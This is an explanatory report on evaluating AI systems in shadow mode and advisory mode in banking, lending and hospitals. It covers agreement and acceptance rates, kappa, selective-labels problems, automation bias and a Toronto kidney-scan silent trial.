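# Shadow-mode and advisory-mode deployment of AI in regulated industries, and what acceptance rates reveal

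## What shadow mode and advisory mode are

Shadow mode and advisory mode are two ways of running an artificial intelligence (AI) system on real cases before it has authority over any of them. In shadow mode, the system processes live cases and its outputs are logged but not shown to the people who decide the cases. In advisory mode, those people see the output as a suggestion or draft, which they may accept, edit or reject. Hospitals, banks, insurers and public agencies use both modes, usually after testing a system on old records and before letting it act alone.

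Regulated organisations deploy AI in steps because someone is responsible for each decision. A doctor is responsible for a treatment, and a bank's compliance officer for a report to the authorities, whatever software they consulted. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which does not cover generative AI, holds each bank responsible for choosing controls that suit its own models. Errors can be unlawful as well as costly, since a bank that overlooks a suspicious payment may have breached a legal duty to report it. Deploying in steps limits how many cases a faulty system can affect before anyone notices.

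### One alert at a bank

Suppose a bank's monitoring software flags a catering company that deposited a little under $10,000 in cash on each of six days in one month, then wired $55,000 abroad. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so the company may be trying to avoid a report, or it may be depositing its ordinary takings. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury bureau that collects such reports, stated jointly with four other regulators that a bank need not report a customer for making deposits near the threshold unless it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is evading the rule.

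The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, describes the usual human procedure for handling an alert. An investigator researches the alert, writes up the findings with a recommendation, and passes them to a final decision maker, who may be one person or a committee. If the activity is suspicious, the bank has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. This period starts when the review gives the bank reason for suspicion, which may be well after the software raised the alert. Staff who know the customer may think a report is unnecessary, but the ABA Banking Journal (2021) advised American bankers that the compliance officer makes the final decision.

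The bank now wants to add an AI system that reads the alert and the customer's file, recommends closing or escalating the case, and drafts the reasons. It can introduce the system in four stages.

| Stage | Who sees the output | Who decides the case | What the bank logs | What the bank can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | Developers and validators | Nobody: staff settled it long ago | The output beside the old decision | Whether the system can reproduce known answers |
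| Shadow mode | An evaluation team, afterwards | Analyst and compliance officer | Output, input data and time, then the human decision | Whether the system works on live cases, and where it departs from staff |
| Advisory mode | The analyst, during the case | Analyst and compliance officer | Whether the analyst opened, adopted, changed or rejected the output | What people do with the output |
| Limited authority | Reviewers, for a sample | The system for a narrow class, staff for the rest | Every action, every check, every reversal | Whether errors stay tolerable when nobody reads each case |

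### Testing on past data

The bank starts with alerts that its staff have already resolved. Developers hold some of them back while building the system, then compare its answers on those alerts with the recorded ones. The Federal Reserve mentions two versions of this test, out-of-sample testing on cases not used to build the model and out-of-time testing on cases from a different period.

A few figures usually summarise the result. Sensitivity is the share of suspicious cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking. Unlike the other two, AUROC does not depend on where the bank sets its cut-off for flagging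 a case, so it is useful for comparing models but less useful for predicting how many cases staff will have to review. Banks tend to call sensitivity "recall" and to pair it with precision, the share of flagged cases that are suspicious. *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, a position paper from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of banks, uses both terms.

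A system that also writes up its reasons has to get those reasons right as well as the verdict. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reported on a set of 79 money-laundering investigations compiled by Bretton AI, a company that sells AI services to banks. A model passed a case only if it correctly decided whether to escalate it and produced an accurate record that the bank could defend. A system that correctly cleared the caterer but cited an invoice that wasn't in the file would fail.

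A good score on a test set doesn't guarantee that a model will do well on live cases. Test cases are old, and launderers and fraudsters change their methods to avoid detection. Test cases are also cleaner than live data. Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023), in *DEPLOYR*, a description of Stanford's software for running models inside hospital records, point out that researchers train models on a data warehouse several processing steps removed from the live record. A bank's archive can also be cleaner than its live data. By the time the caterer's alert reaches the archive, somebody may have merged two duplicate customer profiles and filled in a missing country code.

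The choice of test cases can also make results less reliable. Corbin and colleagues warn against selecting test groups using facts nobody could have known at the moment of prediction. A bank makes this mistake if it tests only on alerts with complete files, since a file is often complete only because an analyst spent a week collecting documents. The archive may also contain full reasoning for the cases the bank reported but very little for those it dropped. The FFIEC manual advises banks to document decisions not to file a report, but FinCEN said in its 2025 answers, which now take precedence, that they are not required to.

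Testing on archived data also leaves out live conditions such as a data feed that fails overnight, a filing deadline, or an analyst with forty other alerts open. The gap between such tests and live use is wider for generative AI. Singapore's financial regulator notes in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) that free text can vary in so many ways that testers struggle to foresee every situation, and that many newer uses lack a ready set of right answers to test against.

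### Shadow mode

In the second stage, the caterer's alert is live, and an analyst investigates it exactly as before. The system receives the same alert through the bank's working data feed and records its recommendation in a log that nobody on the investigation desk can open.

In the Stanford design, each log entry holds the prediction, the patient's identifier, the time and the input data, and a separate program adds the true outcome once it is known. A bank would add the analyst's recommendation and the officer's final decision. The time is needed for a fair comparison between the system's output and the analyst's decision. If the analyst clears the caterer nine days later, after seeing its invoices, the system's output from the first morning was based on less information.

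In medicine, this stage is called a silent trial. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, define it as integrating the system into its intended operations without affecting patient care, and list "shadow trial" and "silent evaluation" among its other names. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, place it between building a model and testing it in a clinical study. They use it to check whether the patients have changed since training, which groups the model might harm, and how long staff need to enter the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide to software that learns by trial and error, describes the engineering equivalent, shadow mode, which comes after simulator tests. The new controller records what it would have done while the old one keeps running the equipment.

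People use these terms loosely, though. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found widely varying terms and no formal guidelines for such trials in health care. In *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026), a plan for computer-security teams, the "shadow-mode pilot" bars automated responses but has analysts review the work, which is closer to what this report calls advisory mode. The difference matters because people make decisions independently of the system only while its output is hidden from them.

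The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the system and the human reach the same decision. It is meaningful because they decide separately. When they differ, the bank can't tell from the rate who was right. To find out, the bank needs adjudication, in which independent experts review the case and settle which decision was correct, ideally without knowing which came from the machine. Even the experts may disagree, because the decision to file a report is, according to the FFIEC, "an inherently subjective judgment".

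Some disagreements can't be checked against an outcome. If a lender turns an applicant down, it never learns whether that person would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem: the true outcome is visible only when the human made a certain decision, such as granting the loan. The problem is bad for banks in money laundering cases, because law enforcement, rather than the bank, has to establish the underlying crime. If the analyst closes the caterer's alert, quite possibly nobody looks at it again, and the closure stays in the records as correct even if the caterer was laundering money. Adjudicators can partly correct for this by reopening a sample of closed alerts.

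A bank can also use shadow mode to check whether its data and system connections work. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to AI agents for smaller companies, expects shadow mode to expose missing data, fragile connections between systems, false escalations, and corrections that employees had been making without any record. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* gives another reason for shadow mode: live data have the true mix of cases and variation in how hospitals take images, which archived data may lack.

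The Wolfsberg Group is less keen on running an old and a new monitoring system side by side, which it calls "an artefact of a less advanced testing environment". It argues that a new model should find different things from the old one, so counting matches between them has little value. It would have banks test the new model on historical data against fresh criteria, with experts rating a sample of its alerts. This is a good argument against treating agreement as the target, but historical data cannot settle the worry about feeds, timing and incomplete files. The group is also writing mainly about models that raise alerts, and a system that investigates alerts depends more on what is in the file that day.

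### Advisory mode

Once the bank trusts the connections and has looked into the disagreements, it shows the output to the analyst. The caterer's alert now arrives with a recommendation to escalate and a draft of the reasons. Many banks have kept generative AI at about this stage. The Singapore regulator found in 2024 that most of the banks it reviewed had begun with tools that assist staff, and typically limited how long their pilots ran and how many people used them.

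The log changes character here. It records what the analyst did with the suggestion, and several measures come from it:

- The acceptance rate is the share of suggestions shown to a person that the person adopts, with or without changes.
- The first-pass acceptance rate is the share of outputs that the person adopts at the first review, with no change and no second attempt.
- The override rate is the share of recommendations that the person decides against.
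- The edit rate is the share of adopted outputs that the person changed first. Edit distance measures how much changed, for instance by counting the words added, removed or replaced.

In advisory mode, the analyst sees the system's answer before giving their own, so the two are not separate judgments, and an acceptance rate is not an agreement rate, though people often read it as one. An analyst who accepts a recommendation may have found it convincing or may simply have gone along with it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong or when other evidence contradicts it. It cannot occur in shadow mode, because the people making the judgments do not see the system's output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, for example, reports an evaluation in Britain's National Health Service in which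 radiologists could not see the output.

A bank can test for automation bias by planting wrong suggestions and measuring how often reviewers catch them. It might show reviewers a confident recommendation to close an alert that experts have already judged suspicious, and have a supervisor ready to step in before anyone acts on it.

### What counts as an accepted suggestion

All these rates depend on the denominator the bank uses. Suppose the system attaches a suggestion to each of 100 alerts. Analysts open 40 of the suggestions. They adopt 24 as written, adopt another 6 after rewording the reasons, and reject the other 10. They never open the remaining 60, but their own decisions on those alerts match the system's in 50 cases and differ in 10.

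| What the bank counts | Acceptance rate | First-pass acceptance rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only suggestions that analysts opened | 30 of 40 (75%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Every suggestion the system produced | 30 of 100 (30%) | 24 of 100 (24%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Any final decision that matches the suggestion | 80 of 100 (80%) | Unknown | 20 of 100 (20%) |

So the same week gives an acceptance rate of 30%, 75% or 80%. The 80% is the most misleading, because in 50 of those 80 cases nobody had read the advice. The 75% omits the suggestions analysts ignored, which were most of what the system produced. The word "shown" in the definition also leaves some ambiguity, since a suggestion in a panel that is always open has arguably been shown to everyone, while one behind a button has not. The edit rate is 20% (6 of 30) on either of the first two counts, since its denominator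 is adopted outputs. A published acceptance rate means little without the number of suggestions produced, the number opened, and the rule for what counts as adopted.

### Limited authority with sampled checks

In the last stage, the system acts on some cases before anyone has looked at them. The bank might let it close repeat alerts on a payroll transfer that staff have cleared many times, but still send the caterer's case, which involves cash and a foreign wire, to an analyst. Reviewers check a sample of the closures afterwards. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one practitioner speaking about the energy industry described how to start with a person in the loop, build confidence, and then "incrementally release the human".

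Engineers call a small live release of this kind a canary deployment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* allows full deployment only after operators have tested their monitoring and their means of switching back. The Singapore regulator found similar precautions among banks, including warning thresholds for declining performance, manual fallback processes and, at a few banks, a kill switch for critical systems.

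The bank now relies on its sample to find mistakes, and a small sample can easily miss rare ones. If one in 500 of the system's closures is wrong, a random sample of 100 closures has about an 82% chance of containing no errors.

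## What agreement and acceptance can show in principle

Suppose the bank runs its system in shadow mode on 10,000 alerts, of which 200 need escalation. The staff escalate 140 of those and miss the other 60. They also escalate 196 alerts that don't need it, so they escalate 336 in all and clear 9,664. The system has a fault and clears all 10,000 alerts.

| | Staff escalate | Staff clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
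| System escalates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System clears | 336 (140 suspicious, 196 innocent) | 9,664 (60 suspicious, 9,604 innocent) | 10,000 |

The system and the staff both clear the same 9,664 alerts, so their agreement rate is 96.6%, but the system misses all 200 suspicious alerts. Those 200 mistakes are still fewer than the 256 made by the staff, who miss 60 suspicious alerts and raise 196 false alarms. When only 2% of cases need action, a system that never acts can score well on both agreement and total errors.

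### Kappa and McNemar's test

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects the agreement rate for matches that would happen by chance. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e is the rate expected if each side kept its own share of escalations but spread them over the alerts at random. The staff clear 96.64% of alerts and the system clears 100%, so p_e = 0.9664 × 1 + 0.0336 × 0 = 0.9664. This equals the observed rate, so kappa is zero, which means the system's answers match the staff's no more often than they would by chance.

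Kappa reveals the faulty system, but it measures how closely a system's decisions match the staff's, not how good the system's decisions are. Three other systems run on the same alerts show the difference.

| System | Agreement with staff | Kappa | Suspicious alerts missed | Innocent alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears everything | 96.6% | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Catches more than the staff | 96.6% | 0.51 | 20 | 196 |
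| Makes no mistakes | 97.4% | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the staff exactly | 100% | 1 | 60 | 196 |

The flawless system scores only 0.51 because it differs from the staff on all 256 of their mistakes, while the copy repeats those mistakes and gets a perfect score.

McNemar's test uses only the disagreements, to check whether they lean in one direction. If x disagreements go one way and y the other, the statistic is (x − y)² / (x + y). A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if both directions were equally likely. When applied to the raw decisions, the test shows only whether one side escalates more often than the other. Once experts have adjudicated the disagreements, it can also compare the two sides' errors.

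Even then, the test needs careful interpretation. Of the 336 disagreements with the faulty system, which never escalates anything, the staff were right in 140 and the system in 196. The statistic is 56² / 336, or 9.3, in the system's favour. The system comes out ahead because the test counts a missed launderer and a needless escalation as equal errors, and innocent alerts outnumber suspicious ones by 49 to 1.

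The bank should therefore run the test separately on suspicious and innocent alerts. Take the system that catches more than the staff, and suppose it catches 50 suspicious alerts that the staff miss, while the staff catch 10 that it misses. The statistic is 26.7, well beyond what chance would explain. On innocent alerts, suppose each side raises 138 false alarms that the other avoids, which gives a statistic of zero. The bank then has good evidence that the system catches more without raising more false alarms.

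### Errors that both sides make

Expert time is expensive, so a bank may send its adjudicators only the disagreements. With the faulty system, they would review 336 alerts and find 140 suspicious ones, all of which the staff had caught. They would not review the 60 suspicious alerts that both the staff and the system missed, because those are agreements. If the bank assumed that agreements were correct, it would conclude that its staff catch every suspicious alert, when they catch 140 out of 200.

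Reviewing only the cases where the system and the staff disagree is enough to show which makes more errors, because shared errors add equally to both totals. But the review misses those shared errors, so it can't show how many errors either makes overall. Shared errors are more likely than they may seem, because a system trained on the staff's past decisions will have learned some of their mistakes, and both may be working from the same incomplete file.

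So the adjudicators need a random sample of the agreements as well, and it has to be fairly large. The 60 shared misses are about one in 161 of the alerts that both sides cleared. A sample of 100 has a 54% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 500 has a 4% chance. If a sample of 500 contained three, the bank would estimate 58 among all the alerts that both sides cleared, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12 to about 170. The bank can improve this estimate by sampling more heavily where it expects more misses, for instance among alerts that the system only narrowly cleared, as long as it records the sampling rates and weights the results to match.

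### When only some outcomes exist

Adjudication works if an expert can recognise the right answer from the file. Adjudication can't solve the selective labels problem in lending, because no file shows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) and studied it mainly through bail decisions.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a company that made very small loans while he was a graduate student. The repayment records showed who was right when the model was stricter than the loan officer, but not when it was more lenient, because applicants the officer refused had no loan to repay.

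Suppose an officer approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 39 of them default, a rate of 6.5%. A model running in shadow mode would approve 620. The officer also approved 540 of these, of whom 27 defaulted, and refused the other 80. The model's default rate could be anywhere from 4.4% (27 in 620), if all 80 would have repaid, to 17.3% (107 in 620), if all 80 would have defaulted. It is lower than the officer's only if no more than 13 of the 80 would have defaulted, which the shadow run cannot show.

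The uncertainty depends on the size of this unknown group. If refusing a good payer counts as badly as approving a defaulter, each of the 80 is an error for either the model or the officer, but not both. Of the 60 people whom only the officer approved, 48 repaid and 12 defaulted, so the model makes 36 more errors than the officer in that group. When the unknown group is included, the model makes anywhere from 44 fewer errors than the officer to 116 more. This range is 160 wide, twice the size of the unknown group, a result that D'Amour derives in general form.

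Real lending data suggest the problem is large. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses records from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. Of the 39,579 applications Monedo had accepted in the ordinary way, 39% led to arrears of at least three months, compared with 66% of the 1,967 it had approved at random. When the researchers used ordinary accepted loans to estimate a scoring model's AUROC on the random sample, the estimate was typically off by 0.12, which is a large error.

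### Partial remedies for missing outcomes

Approving some applicants at random, as Monedo did, is the most direct remedy. It is also costly, since about 1,300 of those 1,967 loans went bad, and it would be unacceptable in other fields. A hospital, for example, can't withhold treatment at random to see whether a warning was right.

A cheaper option is to fill in the missing outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues used the default risk that an earlier model had assigned to each refused applicant to simulate whether they would default, then averaged the results over many simulations. This cut the typical error in AUROC from 0.12 to 0.01. The more common method of giving extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones did no better on AUROC than ignoring refusals. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that weighting can fail when experts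 find some people so easy to refuse that the data include no outcomes for anyone like them. It proposes inferring the missing outcomes from the experts' consistent decisions in such cases. This seems reasonable when the experts are right, but if they share a mistake, the inferred outcomes will repeat it.

All these methods are less reliable if the officer knew something that isn't in the data. Kozodoi and colleagues mention lenders who refuse applicants because of a court judgment that their scoring model doesn't include. The refused applicants are riskier than accepted ones with the same recorded data, so the evaluation overrates a model that would have approved them. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden factors makes evaluations misleading.

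Lakkaraju and colleagues partly overcome this difficulty with a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose a lender assigns applicants to officers more or less at random, and one officer approves 80% while another approves 60%. The model ranks the lenient officer's approved applicants by risk and drops the riskiest quarter, which leaves 60% of that officer's applicants. The remaining applicants all have repayment records, so the lender can compare their default rate with the strict officer's. The method can't assess anyone whom even the lenient officer refused.

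*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied similar reasoning to 758,027 defendants in New York City, where chance largely determines which judge hears a case. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed a share of defendants that was 13.0 percentage points higher and reduced failures to appear in court by 18.7%. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by raising the share jailed by only 6.3 points. This comparison needs outcomes only for people whom the lenient judges released.

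In the journal version, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) gave the paper's better-known estimate, that ranking defendants by predicted risk could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% at the same jailing rate. This estimate requires a further assumption. The policy would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the estimate assumes they would behave like similar defendants whom judges released. To test whether judges benefited from information missing from the records, the researchers trained a second model to imitate the judges using only recorded facts. It outperformed them, which suggests that the other influences on the judges were mostly noise. This is good evidence about bail hearings in New York, but weaker evidence about lending, where a loan officer may have known the applicant's business for years.

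Another approach is to randomise which cases come with advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) showed that researchers can then tell whether advice reduces errors, even though many outcomes remain missing. Suppose officers decide 2,000 applications and see advice on a randomly chosen 1,000. The groups with and without advice should then contain about the same number of people who would default, N, although N is unknown.

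- The officers' first kind of error is approving someone who defaults, and the lender can count those cases.
- Their other kind is refusing someone who would have repaid. The number of these is refusals minus the would-be defaulters among them, which is refusals − (N − approved defaulters).
- The total is therefore 2 × approved defaulters + refusals − N. When the lender subtracts one group's total from the other's, N cancels.

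If officers without advice refuse 400 people and approve 39 who default, while officers with advice refuse 380 and approve 35 who default, the advice has prevented 28 errors. The calculation assumes that the advice affects repayment only by changing the officers' decisions, so officers shouldn't tell applicants about it.

Randomising advice doesn't show exactly how a system would perform alone, because the system would approve some people whom officers in both groups refuse, and those people's outcomes are missing. D'Amour explains that combining the two groups narrows the range of possible answers. The more recent *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only by assuming, among other things, that the recorded facts account for which outcomes are missing.

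### Warnings that look false because staff prevented the harm

Hospitals have missing outcomes too. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that screens electrocardiograms, which are cheap and common, for structural heart disease. Only an echocardiogram, an expensive ultrasound scan of the heart, can confirm the disease. The model's accuracy is therefore known only for patients whose doctors ordered that scan, and the disease may be more or less common in other patients.

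Even when an outcome exists, staff may have changed it. For example, a model in a silent trial might predict that a patient will deteriorate. The nurse can't see the prediction but notices the patient's falling blood pressure and calls a doctor, who starts treatment, and the patient recovers. The log contains a warning followed by no deterioration, which an evaluator will count as a false alarm.

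This can make a good model look poor. Suppose 100 patients on a ward would deteriorate without prompt treatment, and the model warns about 80 of them. It also warns about 40 patients who were never in danger. Judged by what would have happened without treatment, 80 of its 120 warnings are right, a precision of 67%. But suppose staff, working on their own, rescue 60% of the patients in danger, including 48 of the 80. Only 32 warnings then precede a recorded deterioration, so the measured precision is 27%, and it would be lower still if staff rescued more of the patients the model warned about.

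Bail is an extreme case of this. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that a defendant in jail cannot fail to appear for trial, so a judge's decision to jail someone prevents the outcome that the model predicts. Advisory mode makes the problem worse because staff may act on the warning itself, and if they prevent the harm, it cannot confirm that the warning was correct.

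Evaluators can count the start of treatment as confirmation of a warning, but this also gives the model credit when doctors treat someone who didn't need it. They can also have experts read the notes and judge where the patient's condition was heading. Recording when each warning came and when staff first acted would also help, because some of the 48 warnings may have been correct but useless, arriving after the nurse was already on the phone.

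### What an acceptance rate can hide

An acceptance rate mixes the quality of the suggestions with the behaviour of the people reviewing them. Let q be the share of suggestions that are right, a the chance that a reviewer accepts a right one, and b the chance that a reviewer accepts a wrong one. Reviewers accept right suggestions in a share q·a of all cases and wrong ones in a share (1 − q)·b. The acceptance rate A is the sum:

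A = q·a + (1 − q)·b

The bank's log gives A, but many combinations of q, a and b produce the same A. Here are two offices that each review 1,000 suggestions.

| | Good system, perfect reviewers (q = 0.9, a = 1, b = 0) | Poor system, lax reviewers (q = 0.6, a = 0.95, b = 0.825) |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 900 | 570 |
| Right and rejected | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong and accepted | 0 | 330 |
| Wrong and rejected | 100 | 70 |
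| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |

In the second office, 33% of all suggestions are wrong but accepted, and these make up more than a third of everything the reviewers approve.

Changes in the rate are just as ambiguous. Suppose a bank starts with q = 0.8, a = 0.95 and b = 0.2, which gives an acceptance rate of 80%, and a year later the rate is 90%. The system may have improved until 93% of its suggestions were right, which would reduce wrong suggestions that reviewers accept from 4% of all suggestions to a little over 1%. Or the system may not have improved, and reviewers who used to accept 20% of its wrong suggestions now accept 70%, which would raise that share from 4% to 14%.

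The acceptance rate is much more informative once the bank knows q, which it can estimate by having experts judge a random sample of suggestions. Reviewers can't accept more correct suggestions than there are, so at least A − q of all suggestions must be wrong and accepted. If A is 90% and q is 60%, that share is at least 30% and at most 40%, since only 40% of suggestions are wrong. An acceptance rate well above the system's accuracy is therefore a warning sign. If A and q are both 90%, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 10%, so the bank needs to measure b directly, for example by planting errors.

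The formula assumes that each suggestion is either right or wrong. But a reviewer may accept a wrong draft and correct it before use. The log counts that as an acceptance, although the reviewer did the job well. For drafts, b measures harm only if it excludes the errors that reviewers corrected.

### Appropriate reliance

An accepted suggestion may be correct and still have changed nothing, because the reviewer might have reached the same answer alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues measured this in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge deciding whether to require cash bail saw a recommendation based on a risk score in a random selection of cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where it was shown, a seemingly fairly high acceptance rate, and in 69.9% of the cases where it was not. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points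 and did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

"Appropriate reliance" means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that tried to measure it. Some reported how often people agreed with the AI or changed their minds after seeing its advice. Raees and Papangelis conclude that neither figure shows whether relying on the advice was appropriate, because neither depends on whether the advice was right.

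About half the studies used a pair of measures that take into account whether the person and the AI were right. The person first decides alone, then sees the AI's advice and makes a final decision. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

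Suppose an analyst handles 1,000 yes-or-no cases this way.

| First decision | AI advice | Cases | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 740 | Right in all 740 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | Right in 24, wrong in 36 |
| Wrong | Right | 160 | Right in 120, wrong in 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | Wrong in all 40 |

The final decision matches the advice in 936 cases, an acceptance rate of 93.6%. In 780 of those, the analyst had already chosen the same answer. The analyst switched to the AI's answer in only 156 cases, correcting 120 errors and introducing 36. Relative AI reliance is 75% (120 of 160) and relative self-reliance is 40% (24 of 60). The analyst finishes with 884 right answers, up from 800 but fewer than the 900 the AI would have got alone.

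A bank can't calculate these measures from an ordinary advisory-mode log, because the log doesn't record the analyst's judgment before seeing the AI's output. The bank could ask analysts for a first decision on a sample of cases, which would take some extra work. But it should be cautious about applying the research results to its own analysts. In 20 of the 22 studies the participants were novices, and seven studies used simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis also note that most of this work concerns tasks with a fixed right answer, so the measures don't transfer easily to a drafted report, which can be good or bad in several ways.

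### How much a clean record proves

When a system has handled several hundred cases without a serious failure, the rule of three gives a quick estimate of how high its failure rate could still be. If there have been no failures in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

The rule comes from finding the failure rate p at which a run of n cases would have only a 5% chance of containing no failures. That chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting it to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. After 300 clean cases, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean cases, which is a useful yardstick for official pilots that loosen supervision after a set number of cases. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

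The rule assumes that the cases are independent and that future cases will resemble them. Three hundred alerts about the same ten customers provide much less evidence than 300 independent alerts, and the count of cases restarts with each new version of the model. The count should include only cases in which the failure could have happened. If the bank is worried about missing launderers and 2% of alerts are suspicious, 3,000 alerts contain only about 60 chances to miss one. Even if the system catches all 60, it could still be one that misses 5% of suspicious alerts.

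Finally, the rule assumes that someone notices every failure. Reviewers who accept 82.5% of wrong suggestions notice only 17.5% of them. If they report no errors in 300 suggestions, the bank can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% contain an error its reviewers would notice, but close to 6% could still be wrong.

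## Silent trials in hospitals

Researchers were comparing computers with doctors long before anyone used the term "silent trial". In 1972 the surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds, England, published a comparison between a program that worked out the most likely cause of acute abdominal pain and the doctors who examined the same patients. The program was right more often than the senior doctors. In 1979 a team evaluating MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, asked specialists to rate treatment plans for written cases of meningitis without telling them which plans came from the program and which from physicians. The program's plans did at least as well as the physicians'. A careful silent trial today follows patients as they arrive, as the Leeds team did, and hides the source of each answer from the judges, as the MYCIN team did.

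### The Toronto kidney trial

Kwong and colleagues at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto gave an unusually full account of a silent trial that went wrong. They had built a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine drains poorly. In some infants the swelling resolves by itself, while others have an obstruction and need surgery. Doctors usually tell them apart by repeating ultrasounds every three to six months for several years. Some children also have a test that involves a radioactive tracer, a needle in a vein and a urinary catheter. A model that could identify the surgical cases from early scans might spare many children that test and get others to surgery sooner.

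The researchers had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children and kept a random fifth for testing. On the test set, the model's AUROC was 0.90. They set the cut-off to catch about 90% of obstructed kidneys, which gave a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%.

The silent trial ran from August to December 2020. Clinicians treated children as usual while a separate research team fed the model the images from each visit and recorded its predictions. The researchers later looked up which children had surgery. The trial covered 523 scans from 150 children, and 136 of the scans showed kidneys that turned out to be obstructed. The model flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100%, its specificity was zero, and its AUROC fell to 0.50.

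The team suspected three changes. The children in the trial were younger, averaging 35 weeks old compared with 61. Right kidneys made up 42% of the obstructed ones, up from 36%. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and brightness adjustments. The team tried to address each change in turn.

| Version of the model | Tested on | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
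| Original | Past scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side of kidney added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Same, with every age set to zero | First silent trial | 0.57 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Same, with every side set to zero | First silent trial | 0.54 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Images re-saved as JPEG, no age or side | First silent trial | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
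| Images re-saved as JPEG, with age and side | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Retrained, no age or side | Second silent trial | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |
| Retrained, with age and side | Second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

Giving the model each child's age and which side the kidney was on barely helped, and blanking out either one afterwards helped slightly more.

The researchers then found that the training images were JPEG files, while the trial images were PNG files. Putting the PNG files through the same processing steps didn't solve the problem, but saving the processed images as JPEGs and reading them back in raised AUROC from about 0.5 to 0.84. JPEG discards fine detail to make files smaller, which PNG doesn't do. The model probably depended on traces of that compression, which a doctor would hardly notice.

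The paper's abstract lists age, side and image format as the problems the team found and corrected. The results table suggests that the format was the main problem. Once the team had re-saved the images, adding age and side raised AUROC by 0.01 in the first trial and lowered it by 0.01 in the second, both well within the margin of error. The children were younger, which may explain some of the remaining gap between 0.85 and the original 0.90, but it can't explain the collapse in AUROC.

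The researchers needed a second silent trial, of 711 scans from 202 children, because they had found their fix by experimenting on the data from the first. The model performed well, but they had also retrained it on the first trial's scans, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra data. Despite an AUROC of 0.92, most of the scans flagged in the clinic would have been false alarms. Only 75 of the 711 scans showed obstructed kidneys. With a specificity of 52%, the image-only model would have flagged about 380 scans, of which about 74, or one in five, were obstructed.

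Kwong and colleagues also checked whether the model worked equally well for different groups of children. It detected more than 90% of obstructed kidneys in every group that had any, and 100% in girls. But the figure for girls comes from only six scans, so by the reasoning behind the rule of three, the model could miss as many as 39% of obstructed kidneys in girls. The paper also reports specificity above 50% in every group, though its table gives 48% for children with swelling on the left side.

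### What silent trials measure

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, led by researchers at Adelaide University, found that most silent trials examine much less than the Toronto team did. The researchers screened 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 that met their criteria. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running silent trials in pathology, adds that the 75 came from 16 countries. As far as the software's developers know, only one of the 75, their own, tested a model that reads routinely stained tissue slides.

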